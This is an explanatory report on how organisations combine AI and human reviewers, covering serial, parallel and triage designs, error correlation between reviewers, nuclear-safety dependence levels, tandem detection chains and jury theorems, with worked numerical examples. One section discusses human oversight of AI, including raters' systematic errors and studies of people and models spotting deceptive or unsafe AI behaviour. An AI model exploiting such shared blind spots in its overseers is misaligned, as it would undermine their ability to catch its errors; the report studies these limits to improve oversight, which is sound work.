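# Combining AI and Human Reviewers: Serial, Parallel and Independent Review

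## Serial, parallel and independent review defined

Many organisations now have an AI system and a person check the same material. Hospitals do this with scans, software companies with code changes, and some journals with submitted manuscripts. The value of the second check depends on each reviewer's accuracy and on the organisation's choices about who checks what, who goes first and who sees whose findings. Radiologists, organisation theorists and AI safety researchers have all studied these choices, but mostly using different terms, so comparing their evidence requires common definitions.

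In breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system may both examine a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The image is a *case*, meaning one item for review. An insurance claim, a code change or a manuscript can also be a case. Each reviewer either flags the case as faulty (here, as showing a possible cancer) or clears it. A *miss* is a real fault that a reviewer lets through. A *false alarm* is a sound case, or a sound part of one, that a reviewer flags. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound cases that a reviewer clears. The same terms apply to the process as a whole, which misses a cancer if the patient receives a clean result after all the reviews. Any reviewer can raise sensitivity by flagging more readily, but this usually lowers specificity, so both figures are needed to judge a reviewer's accuracy.

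### Four ways to connect the same two reviewers

In *AI-first* review, the clinic shows the radiologist the AI's output as soon as the image opens. If the radiologist alone makes the final decision, the AI serves as an advisor.

In *human-first* review, the radiologist records a provisional verdict, sees the AI's output, and may then revise the verdict. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared two workflows in clinical imaging. In both, the AI's output listed each finding as present or absent, with a confidence score. In the "two-step" version, participants saw this output only after making a provisional decision.

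Both arrangements are forms of *serial review*, in which reviewers act one after another and the later one sees what the earlier one concluded. Human-first review is a slightly unusual case because the radiologist acts twice, first without the AI's output and then with it. It counts as serial because the radiologist gives the final verdict after seeing that output.

The clinic can also use *parallel review*, in which the radiologist and the AI judge the same image separately and a rule then combines their verdicts. Under an *either-flag rule*, the clinic stops the case if any reviewer flags it, while under a *both-flag rule*, it stops the case only if all of them do. The clinic can instead send disagreements to a *tie-breaker*, another reviewer who resolves them.

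Finally, the clinic can use the AI's score for *triage*, which means deciding how much human review each case receives. One radiologist might read a low-scoring mammogram, while two read a high-scoring one. In more aggressive versions, no person reads the lowest-scoring images.

Real processes often mix these designs. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on one example, the GEMINI study. Two people read every mammogram and a third settled their disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again, with the regions the AI found suspicious marked on the image. The initial reading was parallel, and the panel's review was AI-first.

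The medical literature uses "second reader" for more than one design, so two hospitals that both report using AI as a second reader may be running different processes. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, uses the term for an AI whose results appear after the radiologist has read the scan, which is human-first review. Its "concurrent reader" gives the radiologist access to the AI's results while reading the scan, which this report calls AI-first review. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a systematic review of thirteen publications, uses "second, independent reader" for an AI that produces a separate verdict, which is parallel review.

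### Who reviews what, and who sees what

Two design decisions are easy to confuse. *Task decomposition* determines who reviews which cases, or which parts of a case. *Information flow* determines who sees whose analysis, and when.

| Design | Who reviews which cases | Who sees what, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Both review every case | The person sees the AI's output before judging |
| Human-first | Both review every case | The person sees the AI's output after recording a provisional verdict |
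| Parallel | Both review every case | Neither sees the other's verdict before settling their own |
| Triage | The AI scores every case; its score determines how much human review follows | Still open: the clinic can show the score or hide it |

The distinction matters most in the last row. A clinic that adopts triage has decided how to allocate its radiologists' time, but not yet what to tell them. Even if the clinic hides the score, a radiologist who knows that only high-scoring images reach a certain worklist learns something about the AI's verdict from seeing an image there.

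Existing classifications tend to put decisions about tasks and decisions about information into one list. Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish full delegation to the AI, sequences that run from AI to human or from human to AI, and aggregated decisions. Delegation is a decision about tasks, while the sequences also involve a decision about information. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, come closer to separating the two. They use "hybridization" for combining judgments that people and AI systems make in isolation, for instance by accepting the AI's answer only where its confidence is high, and "rater assistance" for giving the human rater access to an AI's help. They then tested the two together. The AI kept the cases on which it was confident, and people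 received the rest. The researchers held this division fixed while varying how much of the AI's work those people could see.

Decomposition can also divide the work within a single case. On a code change, an AI tool might check every line for known security flaws while a person judges whether the change does what the team wanted. The two reviewers may never examine the same thing, and neither is assigned to look for a flaw that falls outside both tasks.

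On the information side, the central term is *exposure*, which means that one reviewer sees another's verdict or analysis before settling their own. Either the human or the AI can be exposed. A language model that receives the human reviewer's comments along with the manuscript has been exposed, and so has a radiologist who opens an image already marked by the AI. Exposure also varies in degree. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a further group saw the evidence for and against all three price levels.

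A reviewer who sees the AI's output can make two kinds of error. *Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Both definitions depend on whether the advice was correct, so a high rate of agreement with the AI does not prove over-reliance, and a radiologist who often overrules a poor system may be right to do so. Neither error can affect a verdict that a person reaches without seeing the AI's output, but both become possible again when a tie-breaker reads the person's and the AI's opinions.

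### Two senses of independence

In *independent review*, neither reviewer sees the other's judgment before making their own. A clinic can enforce this by hiding the window that shows it. This procedure does not guarantee that the reviewers' errors are statistically independent, which would mean that knowing one reviewer has erred on a case does not change the probability that the other has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it as a tempting mistake to assume that people who do not influence each other make independent judgments. The entry is about voting, but its argument applies directly to review. Secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. These common causes push their judgments in the same direction. Dietrich and Spiekermann's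 *Independent Opinions?* (2013) gives the example of jurors who are more inclined to see the good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Suppose the defendant is innocent and the jurors have never spoken. One juror's vote to acquit is still evidence that the sun was shining, which makes it more likely that the next juror will acquit too.

*Error correlation* is the tendency of two reviewers to fail on the same cases more often than expected by chance. People's errors are well known to correlate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's finding that software teams working independently made correlated mistakes, and a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which such mistakes come from inputs that are hard for everyone. Similarly, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from screening mammography that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult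 for AI systems.

Much of the explanation lies in cues, the individual pieces of evidence on which a reviewer relies. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between expert judges and gave a central place to the correlation between their cues. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, apply the idea to a person with an AI assistant. Their overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already holds:

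λ = (number of cues that both hold) / (number of cues that the AI holds)

If λ is 0.5, half of the AI's evidence is new to the person. On a physics question, a student and an AI that both rely on the standard textbook derivation have a high λ, so their agreement adds little evidence. A person who treats the AI's opinion as entirely fresh evidence counts the shared part twice, an error that economists call correlation neglect. A more capable AI does not necessarily have a lower λ. If the AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected value of λ equals the share of the pool that the person holds, however many cues the AI draws. This result depends on the random draw, so an AI trained on different material could have a lower λ.

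Researchers usually measure error correlation by scoring each reviewer 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then computing the correlation between two reviewers' scores across all cases. A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and +1 means that both were right and wrong on exactly the same cases. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) did this for 999 images in a study of synthetic legal evidence. Four multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, while humans had correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 with each model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.41 for human–model pairs and 0.60 for a pair of models, on tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. In both studies, human and model errors were correlated, but a person was a less redundant partner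 for a model than another model was.

If both reviewers err more often on faulty cases than on sound ones, their errors will be positively correlated across the pooled records, even if the errors are independent within each group. The correlation among faulty cases alone is therefore more useful for predicting shared misses.

When AI and human reviewers make different errors, combining them can produce *complementarity*, which means that the combination is more accurate than either alone. In Shi and colleagues' data, committees of three human raters answered 62.5% of items correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. To benefit from these differences, a review process needs a way to tell which answer to trust on each item. The routing methods that Shi and colleagues tested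 were, on average, no more accurate than the better of the two sources.

### Human error in the oversight of AI

These questions matter especially when the material under review is the output of an AI system, because developers use human judgments to train and check their models. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model toward the answers they preferred. A mistake that raters make consistently can therefore become part of how the model behaves wherever it is used, whereas a radiologist's mistake affects one patient.

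The core question in the UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda is how to train a model to produce good outputs when the people judging it make systematic errors and are less expert at the task than the model. The agenda from the institute (AISI), a government body, lists sources of these errors, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The judges may, for example, be unable to tell from reading the model's code whether it will run. Other AI systems may help them, but these are also less expert than the model in training.

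Several of the agenda's open questions concern review design. AISI asks whether pooling the answers of many raters improves alignment, which would be a parallel design, and whether raters should discuss a case before rating it, which would introduce exposure. It also asks how people can best use AI assistants, and whether they tend to ignore the help (under-reliance) or follow it "slavishly" (over-reliance). The second sense of independence matters here because adding raters averages out the errors that each makes separately but does little about systematic errors, which they all share. An AI assistant helps with those only if it does not make them too.

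### The running example

A single hypothetical process makes the designs easier to compare. It receives 10,000 cases, 100 of them faulty. One person and one AI system are available to review the cases, and they have the following error rates.

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty cases missed | 20% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 85% |
| Share of sound cases falsely flagged | 5% | 8% |
| Specificity | 95% | 92% |

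The AI catches more of the faults but also raises more false alarms, so neither reviewer is better on both measures. Faults are rare, as in most screening work, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms among the very large number of sound cases. The table does not show how many of the 100 faults both reviewers would miss. That number depends on the correlation between their errors, so it cannot be calculated from their separate error rates alone.

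## Calculating what a second reviewer adds

The simplest calculation for the running example assumes that the two reviewers' errors are uncorrelated within each group of cases. Among the 100 faulty cases, the AI is then no more likely to miss a fault the person missed than one the person caught. Among the 9,900 sound cases, it is no more likely to raise a false alarm where the person raised one than where the person didn't. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but it gives a baseline to correct.

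### The two rules with uncorrelated errors

Under the either-flag rule, a fault goes undetected only if both reviewers miss it. The person misses 20% of the faults and the AI misses 15% of those, so the process misses 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. But both reviewers now have to pass a sound case, which happens 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 12.6%.

Under the both-flag rule, the process stops a fault only if both reviewers catch it. That happens for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of faults, so the process misses 32%. False alarms almost disappear, because both reviewers wrongly flag only 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of sound cases.

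| Process | Faults missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Cases flagged | Share of flags that are real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
| AI alone | 15 | 792 | 877 | 10% |
| Either-flag rule | 3 | 1,247 | 1,344 | 7% |
| Both-flag rule | 32 | 40 | 108 | 63% |

The both-flag rule misses more faults than either reviewer would alone, so adding a reviewer can make a process less sensitive. The either-flag rule finds nearly every fault, but someone must follow up 1,344 flags to find 97 faults.

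### Hierarchies, polyarchies and the cost of each error

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines the same trade-off in organisations that choose between projects, where individual judges sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every judge in a sequence approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. If each of two judges approves a given project with probability q, and their errors are uncorrelated, a hierarchy approves it with probability q², which is below q, and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − q)², which is above q. This holds for good and bad projects alike, so a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones than a single judge would, and a polyarchy does the reverse.

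In a review process, clearing a case corresponds to approving a project. The either-flag rule is then a hierarchy, since a case passes only if every reviewer clears it, and the both-flag rule is a polyarchy. Some papers reverse these labels. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats a flag as the decision that needs approval, so its hierarchy is the both-flag rule.

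The choice between the rules depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Adding the AI to the human under the either-flag rule catches 17 more faults and raises 752 more false alarms, or about 44 for each extra fault caught. Adding it under the both-flag rule removes 455 false alarms but misses 12 more faults, or about 38 fewer false alarms for each extra fault missed. The either-flag rule is therefore best if a miss does more harm than about 44 false alarms, and the both-flag rule is best if a miss does less harm than about 38. Between those values, the human alone does best. The AI alone is never the best option in this example.

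The same comparison works for any two processes. Let p be the share of cases that are faulty. The more sensitive process is worth having if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > ((1 − p) / p) × (rise in false alarm rate / fall in miss rate)

For the either-flag rule against the human alone, the right-hand side is 99 × 0.076 / 0.17, which again gives 44. The factor is 99 because faults are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were faulty, it would be 9, and with the same two reviewers and error rates, the either-flag rule would be justified once a miss was more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. A rule that suits a screening clinic may therefore be wrong for a specialist clinic whose patients are much more likely to be ill.

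Reviewing also takes time. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the gains from more extensive evaluation against its cost. In human–AI review, the person's workload depends heavily on the rule. If the AI goes first, the both-flag rule requires the person to review only the 877 cases that the AI flagged, because the others will pass whatever the person decides. The either-flag rule requires the person to review the 9,123 cases that the AI cleared. An organisation short of reviewers may prefer the both-flag rule for this reason alone, even where misses are serious.

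These figures assume that each reviewer's error rates stay the same in every arrangement. In their 1986 article, Sah and Stiglitz identify two ways an organisation's structure affects its performance: it changes the errors individuals make and how those errors combine. The arithmetic here covers only how errors combine, and leaves out any effect of seeing the other reviewer's judgement.

### Adding error correlation

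The formula for correlated errors follows from the definition of correlation. Score each reviewer 1 for every fault missed and 0 for every fault caught. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus m₁m₂, and the standard deviations are √(m₁(1−m₁)) and √(m₂(1−m₂)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Rearranging gives

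joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))

In the running example the square root is about 0.143. At ρ = 0.3 the joint miss rate is 0.030 + 0.3 × 0.143, or about 7.3%, so the either-flag rule misses about seven faults in every 100 instead of three. The AI still misses 15% of all faults, but of the faults that the person misses, which the second check is meant to catch, it misses 36%.

Correlation has the opposite effect on the both-flag rule, lowering its miss rate from 32% to about 28%. When the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, fewer faults are caught by only one of them. If false alarms are also correlated at 0.3, the either-flag rule raises about 1,072 of them instead of 1,247, and the both-flag rule raises about 215 instead of 40. Both rules' miss rates and false-alarm counts then move closer to those of a single reviewer.

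Under the either-flag rule, the AI now finds 12.7 of the 20 faults the person missed and raises 577 additional false alarms. That is about 45 false alarms per extra fault, compared with 44 before, so correlation in this example mainly reduces how many extra faults the second reviewer finds.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

An organisation that does not know ρ can still put bounds on the joint miss rate. Herberger and Boring (2016) set out these bounds for human errors in nuclear plants in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. The joint rate is highest when one reviewer's misses all fall within the other's, so it cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate rates. It is lowest when the reviewers have no misses in common, which is possible only if the separate rates add up to 100% or less. If each reviewer missed 60% of faults, at least 20% of faults would get past both.

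For the running example, the joint miss rate must lie between 0 and 15%. The either-flag rule can never miss more faults than the better reviewer alone, but it may not catch any more. The both-flag rule misses between 20% and 35%. These limits also restrict the correlation ρ to between about −0.21 and 0.84 for this pair. It cannot reach 1 because two reviewers with different miss rates cannot miss exactly the same faults.

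### Dependence levels from nuclear safety

The range from 0 to 15% is too wide for most decisions, and engineers assessing nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. They needed the probability that one operator would make an error and a colleague would miss it, usually without data on the pair. Swain and Guttmann (1980) offered a substitute for such data in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which appeared in final form in 1983. In their method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the analyst judges which of five levels of dependence fits the two tasks and applies that level's formula.

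Let N be the second checker's ordinary miss rate. The formulas give the second checker's miss rate on cases the first checker missed. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure (a miss rate of 1). The weight on certain failure is 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate and 1/2 at high.

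| Level | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Joint misses, AI first | Joint misses, human first | Equivalent ρ, AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 0.04 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 4.7% | 5.4% | 0.12 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 9.0% | 11.5% | 0.42 |
| Complete | 1 | 15.0% | 20.0% | 0.84 |

When the AI reviews first, N is the human's miss rate, 20%. At low dependence, the human misses (1 + 19 × 0.20)/20 = 24% of the faults the AI missed, so together they miss 0.15 × 0.24 = 3.6% of all faults. The human misses 31% of the faults the AI missed at moderate dependence and 60% at high dependence.

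The order of the reviewers should not affect a joint probability, yet the two middle columns differ. At complete dependence with the human first, the formula gives 20%, which exceeds the 15% limit. Herberger and Boring point out this fault using an example in which one event has a probability of 0.7 and the next 0.04. The two cannot occur together more than 4% of the time, but complete dependence implies 70%. (Their article compares a joint probability with a conditional one here, but the objection still holds once this is corrected.) They propose dependence levels that stay within the limits. High dependence is halfway between independence and the maximum possible overlap, intermediate is halfway between independence and high, and low is halfway between independence and intermediate. For the running example, these levels give joint misses of 9%, 6% and 4.5%, whichever reviewer goes first.

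#### How far the levels rest on judgment

Swain and Guttmann called their numbers "interim values", wrote that much of the handbook's modelling was their own judgment, and told analysts to use real data wherever it existed. They had tried other spacings and dropped them because the results looked wrong. A logarithmic scale gave a joint failure probability of about 0.00004 for two tasks that each fail three times in 1,000, which they thought unrealistically low. Spacing the levels at roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to certain failure left too large a gap between zero and low dependence.

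The analyst also has to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when tasks are close together in time or space, or when the people have similar training and status, and choosing the higher level when in doubt. Their example is a man checking his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures again in the same order, dependence is high. If he adds it from the bottom up, dependence is low but not zero, because a 3 that he wrote like an 8 may mislead him both times. After a day he may have forgotten the sums, but he will probably still misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A tax firm that receives a wrong but believable record of his expenses depends on him completely, because it has nothing to check the record against. Similarly, an AI and a person who both work from the same mistaken patient history have nothing to check it against.

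According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades. They tried to replace the weights with measured ones, using student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weight on certain failure ran from 20% to 100%, all above the moderate level. The evidence is thin because each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. Every listed pair had at least one joint failure, so the list cannot show how often dependence is absent. The same student also performed both actions, so the results are a poor guide to two separate reviewers.

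The levels also fit human–AI review badly because Swain and Guttmann designed them for rare errors. Low dependence raises a second checker's normal miss rate of 1% almost sixfold, to 6%, but raises a normal miss rate of 20% only to 24%. In the running example, low and moderate dependence correspond to correlations of 0.04 and 0.12. The human–AI correlations given earlier, which pool all cases, are higher, at 0.26 to 0.41. They suggest that a designer with no data should not treat "low" as the cautious default.

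### Estimating the correlation from past cases

Measurement is better than any of these assumptions, and it needs only simple records. Take a set of cases known to be faulty that both reviewers judged without exposure. Let n be the number of faults, h the number that the human missed, a the number that the AI missed, and b the number that both missed. Then

ρ = (nb − ha) / √(h(n − h)a(n − a))

Suppose the human missed 20 of 100 faults and the AI missed 15, including seven that the human also missed. The formula gives ρ = (700 − 300)/1,428, or 0.28. The joint miss rate under the either-flag rule is seven of 100, or 7%, which doesn't require calculating ρ. The correlation is useful for comparing pairs of reviewers with different error rates, or for roughly forecasting what a more accurate AI would add. A separate calculation on sound cases gives the correlation of false alarms.

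Berger and colleagues use a different measure, Cohen's κ, which is how much two sets of decisions agree beyond what chance would produce. κ is also 0.28 for the 100 faults above. But across faulty and sound cases together, two accurate reviewers can have a high κ just because both are usually right.

The condition about exposure matters because a person who has seen the AI's verdict may copy its mistakes. The correlation would then measure that influence as well as any similarity the reviewers' judgments already had. The set of faults must also include those both reviewers missed. Ordinary records seldom contain these, so the organisation needs another way to find them. Without them, b is zero and the second check looks more effective than it is.

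Small samples leave the joint miss rate very uncertain. With seven joint misses among 100 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%, which covers nearly the whole range from the rate expected with no correlation to the highest rate possible. In the running example, faults make up 1% of cases, so collecting 100 faults would require double review of about 10,000 cases.

### Why strangers miss the same faults

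Differences in difficulty alone can produce a sizeable correlation between the two reviewers' errors. Suppose that 20 of the 100 faults are hard to see and 80 are easy. The person misses 16 of the hard faults and 4 of the easy ones, and the AI misses 11 and 4, so their overall miss rates are still 20% and 15%. If their errors are independent within each group, they both miss 20 × 0.80 × 0.55 = 8.8 of the hard faults and 80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2 of the easy ones. The total is 9, three times the 3 expected if their errors were independent across all 100 faults, and the correlation is 0.42.

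The same effect appears in Eckhardt and Lee's (1985) model of software errors, which they used to work out when running several versions of a program is better than relying on one. Their analysis centers on a function they call the intensity of coincident errors, which describes how prone programmers are to introduce faults that make separate versions fail together. In general, if each reviewer's chance of a miss varies from case to case, the joint miss rate equals m₁m₂ plus the covariance of those chances across cases. When the same cases are hard for both reviewers, the covariance is positive, and separating the reviewers more strictly will not remove it.

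Two reviewers can miss fewer faults together if they find different cases hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and finds that this diversity lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. If the AI in the example missed only 1 of the 20 faults that are hard for people but 14 of the other 80, its overall miss rate would still be 15%, but the pair would miss only about 1.5 faults together, half as many as if their errors were uncorrelated.

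An AI's overall accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to its value as a second reviewer. Under the either-flag rule, an AI that misses 25% of faults but whose errors are uncorrelated with the person's leaves five faults that both miss, while an AI that misses 15% with a correlation of 0.3 leaves seven. An organisation choosing between them would do better to test both on faults its reviewers have missed and compare the false alarms each would add.

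## Limits on longer chains and larger panels

The either-flag and both-flag rules use only two finished verdicts, whereas the second reviewer in a serial process sees the case itself as well as the first reviewer's verdict. With two ideal reviewers, a serial process can always match the best parallel one, but this is not guaranteed with three or more. In either arrangement, adding reviewers does little to reduce errors that they all share.

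### The ideal second reviewer

In a parallel process, an AI and a person judge each case separately, and a rule turns their two verdicts into a decision. In a serial process, the person sees the AI's verdict and then makes the decision. The person can still judge the case exactly as they would have without seeing that verdict, then apply the parallel process's rule to the two verdicts and reach the same decision in every case. Because the person can also decide in other ways, the best serial process is at least as accurate as the best parallel one.

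The result comes from distributed detection, a branch of engineering that studies sensors that each send a short message about what they observe. *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (2014) cites earlier work for the proof for two decision makers, and says parallel networks do better as the number of decision makers grows.

The serial process can also be strictly better than the parallel one, because in parallel review the person must reduce their impression to "flag" or "clear" before knowing what the AI found. Suppose the person in the running example forms one of three impressions of each case.

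| Person's impression | Share of faulty cases | Share of sound cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strong suspicion | 60% | 1% |
| Mild suspicion | 20% | 4% |
| No suspicion | 20% | 95% |

A person who flags every suspicion, mild or strong, has the usual 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A person who sees the AI's verdict can instead flag every strong suspicion, but flag a mild one only if the AI also flagged the case. If their errors are uncorrelated, this rule misses 23 of the 100 faults and raises 131 false alarms. If one miss does as much harm as 40 false alarms, the total harm equals 1,051 false alarms, compared with 1,295 for the person alone. The total is 1,123 for the best parallel rule, which stops a case if the AI flags it or the person strongly suspects it.

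The argument assumes that the second reviewer knows how reliable the first one is and can still form a separate judgment after seeing the first verdict, which people often fail to do. The first reviewer must also pass on all the information the merging rule would have received. For example, if the rule would have used the AI's confidence score, the person needs to see that score too.

### Why long chains stop improving

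The imitation argument fails for a third reviewer. A merging rule for three reviewers combines all three verdicts, but the last reviewer in a chain receives only the second reviewer's verdict and cannot recover the first reviewer's. Papastavrou and Athans (1989) worked out the consequences in *Distributed Detection by a Large Team of Sensors in Tandem*. Each member of their chain receives a separate piece of evidence, combines it with the incoming verdict and passes on a single verdict. The pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, and the members plan their decision rules together to make the final verdict as accurate as possible.

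Suppose half the cases in a queue are faulty, and each reviewer errs on 15% of faulty cases and 15% of sound ones. Adding a second reviewer doesn't lower the overall error rate, because when two equally reliable reviewers disagree, there is no reason to prefer either one's judgement. In the best chain of three, the second reviewer flags a case only if the first did and their own evidence also points to a fault. The third flags it if the second did or if their own evidence points to a fault. This chain errs on 10.5% of cases, while a majority vote of the same three reviewers errs on 6.1%.

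Further reviewers add very little to the chain. If each reviewer's evidence points the right way with odds of a to 1, the error rate of an endless chain is

(a/2 + 1) / (a² + a + 1)

Here a is 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, and the formula gives 9.9%. For any value of a, the error rate of an endless chain of this kind is at least half that of a single reviewer. At some point the incoming verdict becomes more reliable than anything one reviewer could find in the case, so the reviewer does best to pass it on unchanged.

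The chain gets stuck like this whenever there is a limit to how strongly one reviewer's evidence can favour one answer. Without such a limit, some later reviewer will eventually find near-conclusive evidence and correct the verdict, so the error rate can approach zero. In a parallel panel the error rate falls exponentially, with each additional member cutting it by a roughly constant proportion, but *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks* cites a proof that in a chain the fall is always slower than exponential.

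Papastavrou and Athans also studied a "selfish" chain, in which each member minimises the error of their own verdict. They thought this described human organisations better, because people are reluctant to sacrifice their own performance for the team's. A selfish chain's error rate approaches zero only if evidence can be near-conclusive both for a fault and for soundness, whereas a jointly planned chain needs only one of these. They concluded that a growing organisation should expand more in parallel than in series. This contradicted a 1988 claim by Viswanathan and colleagues, whose sensors each used a Neyman–Pearson test, which maximises detections at a fixed false alarm rate.

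An organisation that needs several stages can reduce the loss in two ways. First, it can let reviewers pass on more than a verdict. In theory, a third message besides "flag" and "clear" is enough for a chain's error rate to approach zero, even with limited evidence. Second, it can keep the structure shallow. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008) examines trees in which groups of sensors report to intermediate nodes, which then report upwards. As long as the number of levels stays fixed, one of the two error rates (the miss rate, if soundness is the default assumption) still falls exponentially as the tree grows.

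### A short cascade

Showing reviewers all the earlier verdicts, not just the latest, helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each reviewer in the same queue now tries to make their own verdict correct. Reviewer 1 follows their own evidence. Reviewer 2 does too, since a conflicting first verdict only balances that evidence.

Suppose the first two reviewers clear the case, but reviewer 3's evidence points to a fault. Two pieces of evidence favour soundness and one favours a fault, all equally strong. The evidence of a fault cancels one of the other two pieces, leaving odds of 5.67 to 1 that the case is sound, so reviewer 3 clears it despite their own evidence. Reviewer 4 knows that reviewer 3 would have cleared the case either way, and so learns nothing from the third verdict. Reviewer 4 therefore faces the same choice as reviewer 3 and also clears the case. Banerjee and, separately,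 Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled such sequences in 1992, and economists call them *information cascades*.

When a case is faulty, the first two reviewers both miss it with probability 0.15² = 2.25% and both catch it with probability 0.85² = 72.25%. If they split, their verdicts cancel out and reviewer 3 starts over. The sequence therefore settles on the wrong answer in 2.25/(2.25 + 72.25), or 3.0%, of cases, however many reviewers follow. Five reviewers voting without seeing each other's verdicts would be wrong in 2.7% of cases. The cascade's record can also mislead, because twenty unanimous verdicts may reflect the evidence of only two people.

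### Condorcet's theorem and the shared-error floor

The case for large panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem applies when an odd number of voters choose between two answers, their errors are independent, and each is right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the majority's error rate falls toward zero as voters are added. The majority becomes less accurate with more voters if each is right less than half the time.

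The theorem fails when voters share errors. Suppose that, with probability ρ, all the AI reviewers on a case share one error draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise they err independently. Each still errs with probability q. If Mₙ is the majority's error rate among n independent reviewers, then

majority error = ρq + (1 − ρ)Mₙ

When q is below one half, Mₙ shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but ρq does not change and so sets a floor. For q = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, the floor is 0.06. The table compares this panel with an independent one and with the best jointly planned chain.

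| Reviewers, each with 15% error | Best chain | Independent panel | Panel with ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 7 | 9.9% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| No limit | 9.9% | 0% | 6.0% |

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. But the floor depends on what causes the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 measured in real data does not mean that the floor is 6%.

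Suppose instead that reviewers err independently 49% of the time on a hard 31% of cases and never err on the rest. The average error rate is still 15% and the correlation is still 0.4, but a large enough panel gets every case right, because each member is right slightly more than half the time even on the hard cases. Now suppose the error rate is 66% on a hard 16% of cases and 5% on the rest. The average error rate and the correlation are again 15% and 0.4, but a large panel gets every hard case wrong, so its error rate is about 16%, slightly worse than a single reviewer's. To predict a large panel's accuracy, an organisation needs to know how many cases most of its potential reviewers would get wrong.

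### A model of copying and shared errors

A panel whose members see each other's verdicts can have both problems at once. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, models them together. AI reviewers share an error draw with probability ρ, as above. An AI reviewer exposed to an earlier verdict copies it with probability η and otherwise keeps its own judgment. Human reviewers err independently of one another and of the AI. Wang compares 86 arrangements, including blind and exposed votes, chains in which the last reviewer decides, and "gates" that send disagreements to a separate human arbiter. In most of them, a person or an AI proposes an answer and one to seven AI reviewers check it.

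In one comparison, three AI reviewers check an AI's proposal and all four vote. Each has a 10% error rate, and ρ is 0.1.

| | No copying | Copying with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers unanimously back the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Reviewers unanimously back it when it is wrong | 10.1% | 59.6% |
| Majority decision is wrong | 3.52% | 9.64% |

Copying makes the panel look more certain while removing nearly all its advantage over a single AI. A blind vote keeps the error rate at 3.52% however inclined the reviewers are to copy. But blinding helps much less when the reviewers already share most of their errors. With ρ at 0.8 and the same copying rate, blinding lowers the majority's error rate only from 9.92% to 8.56%.

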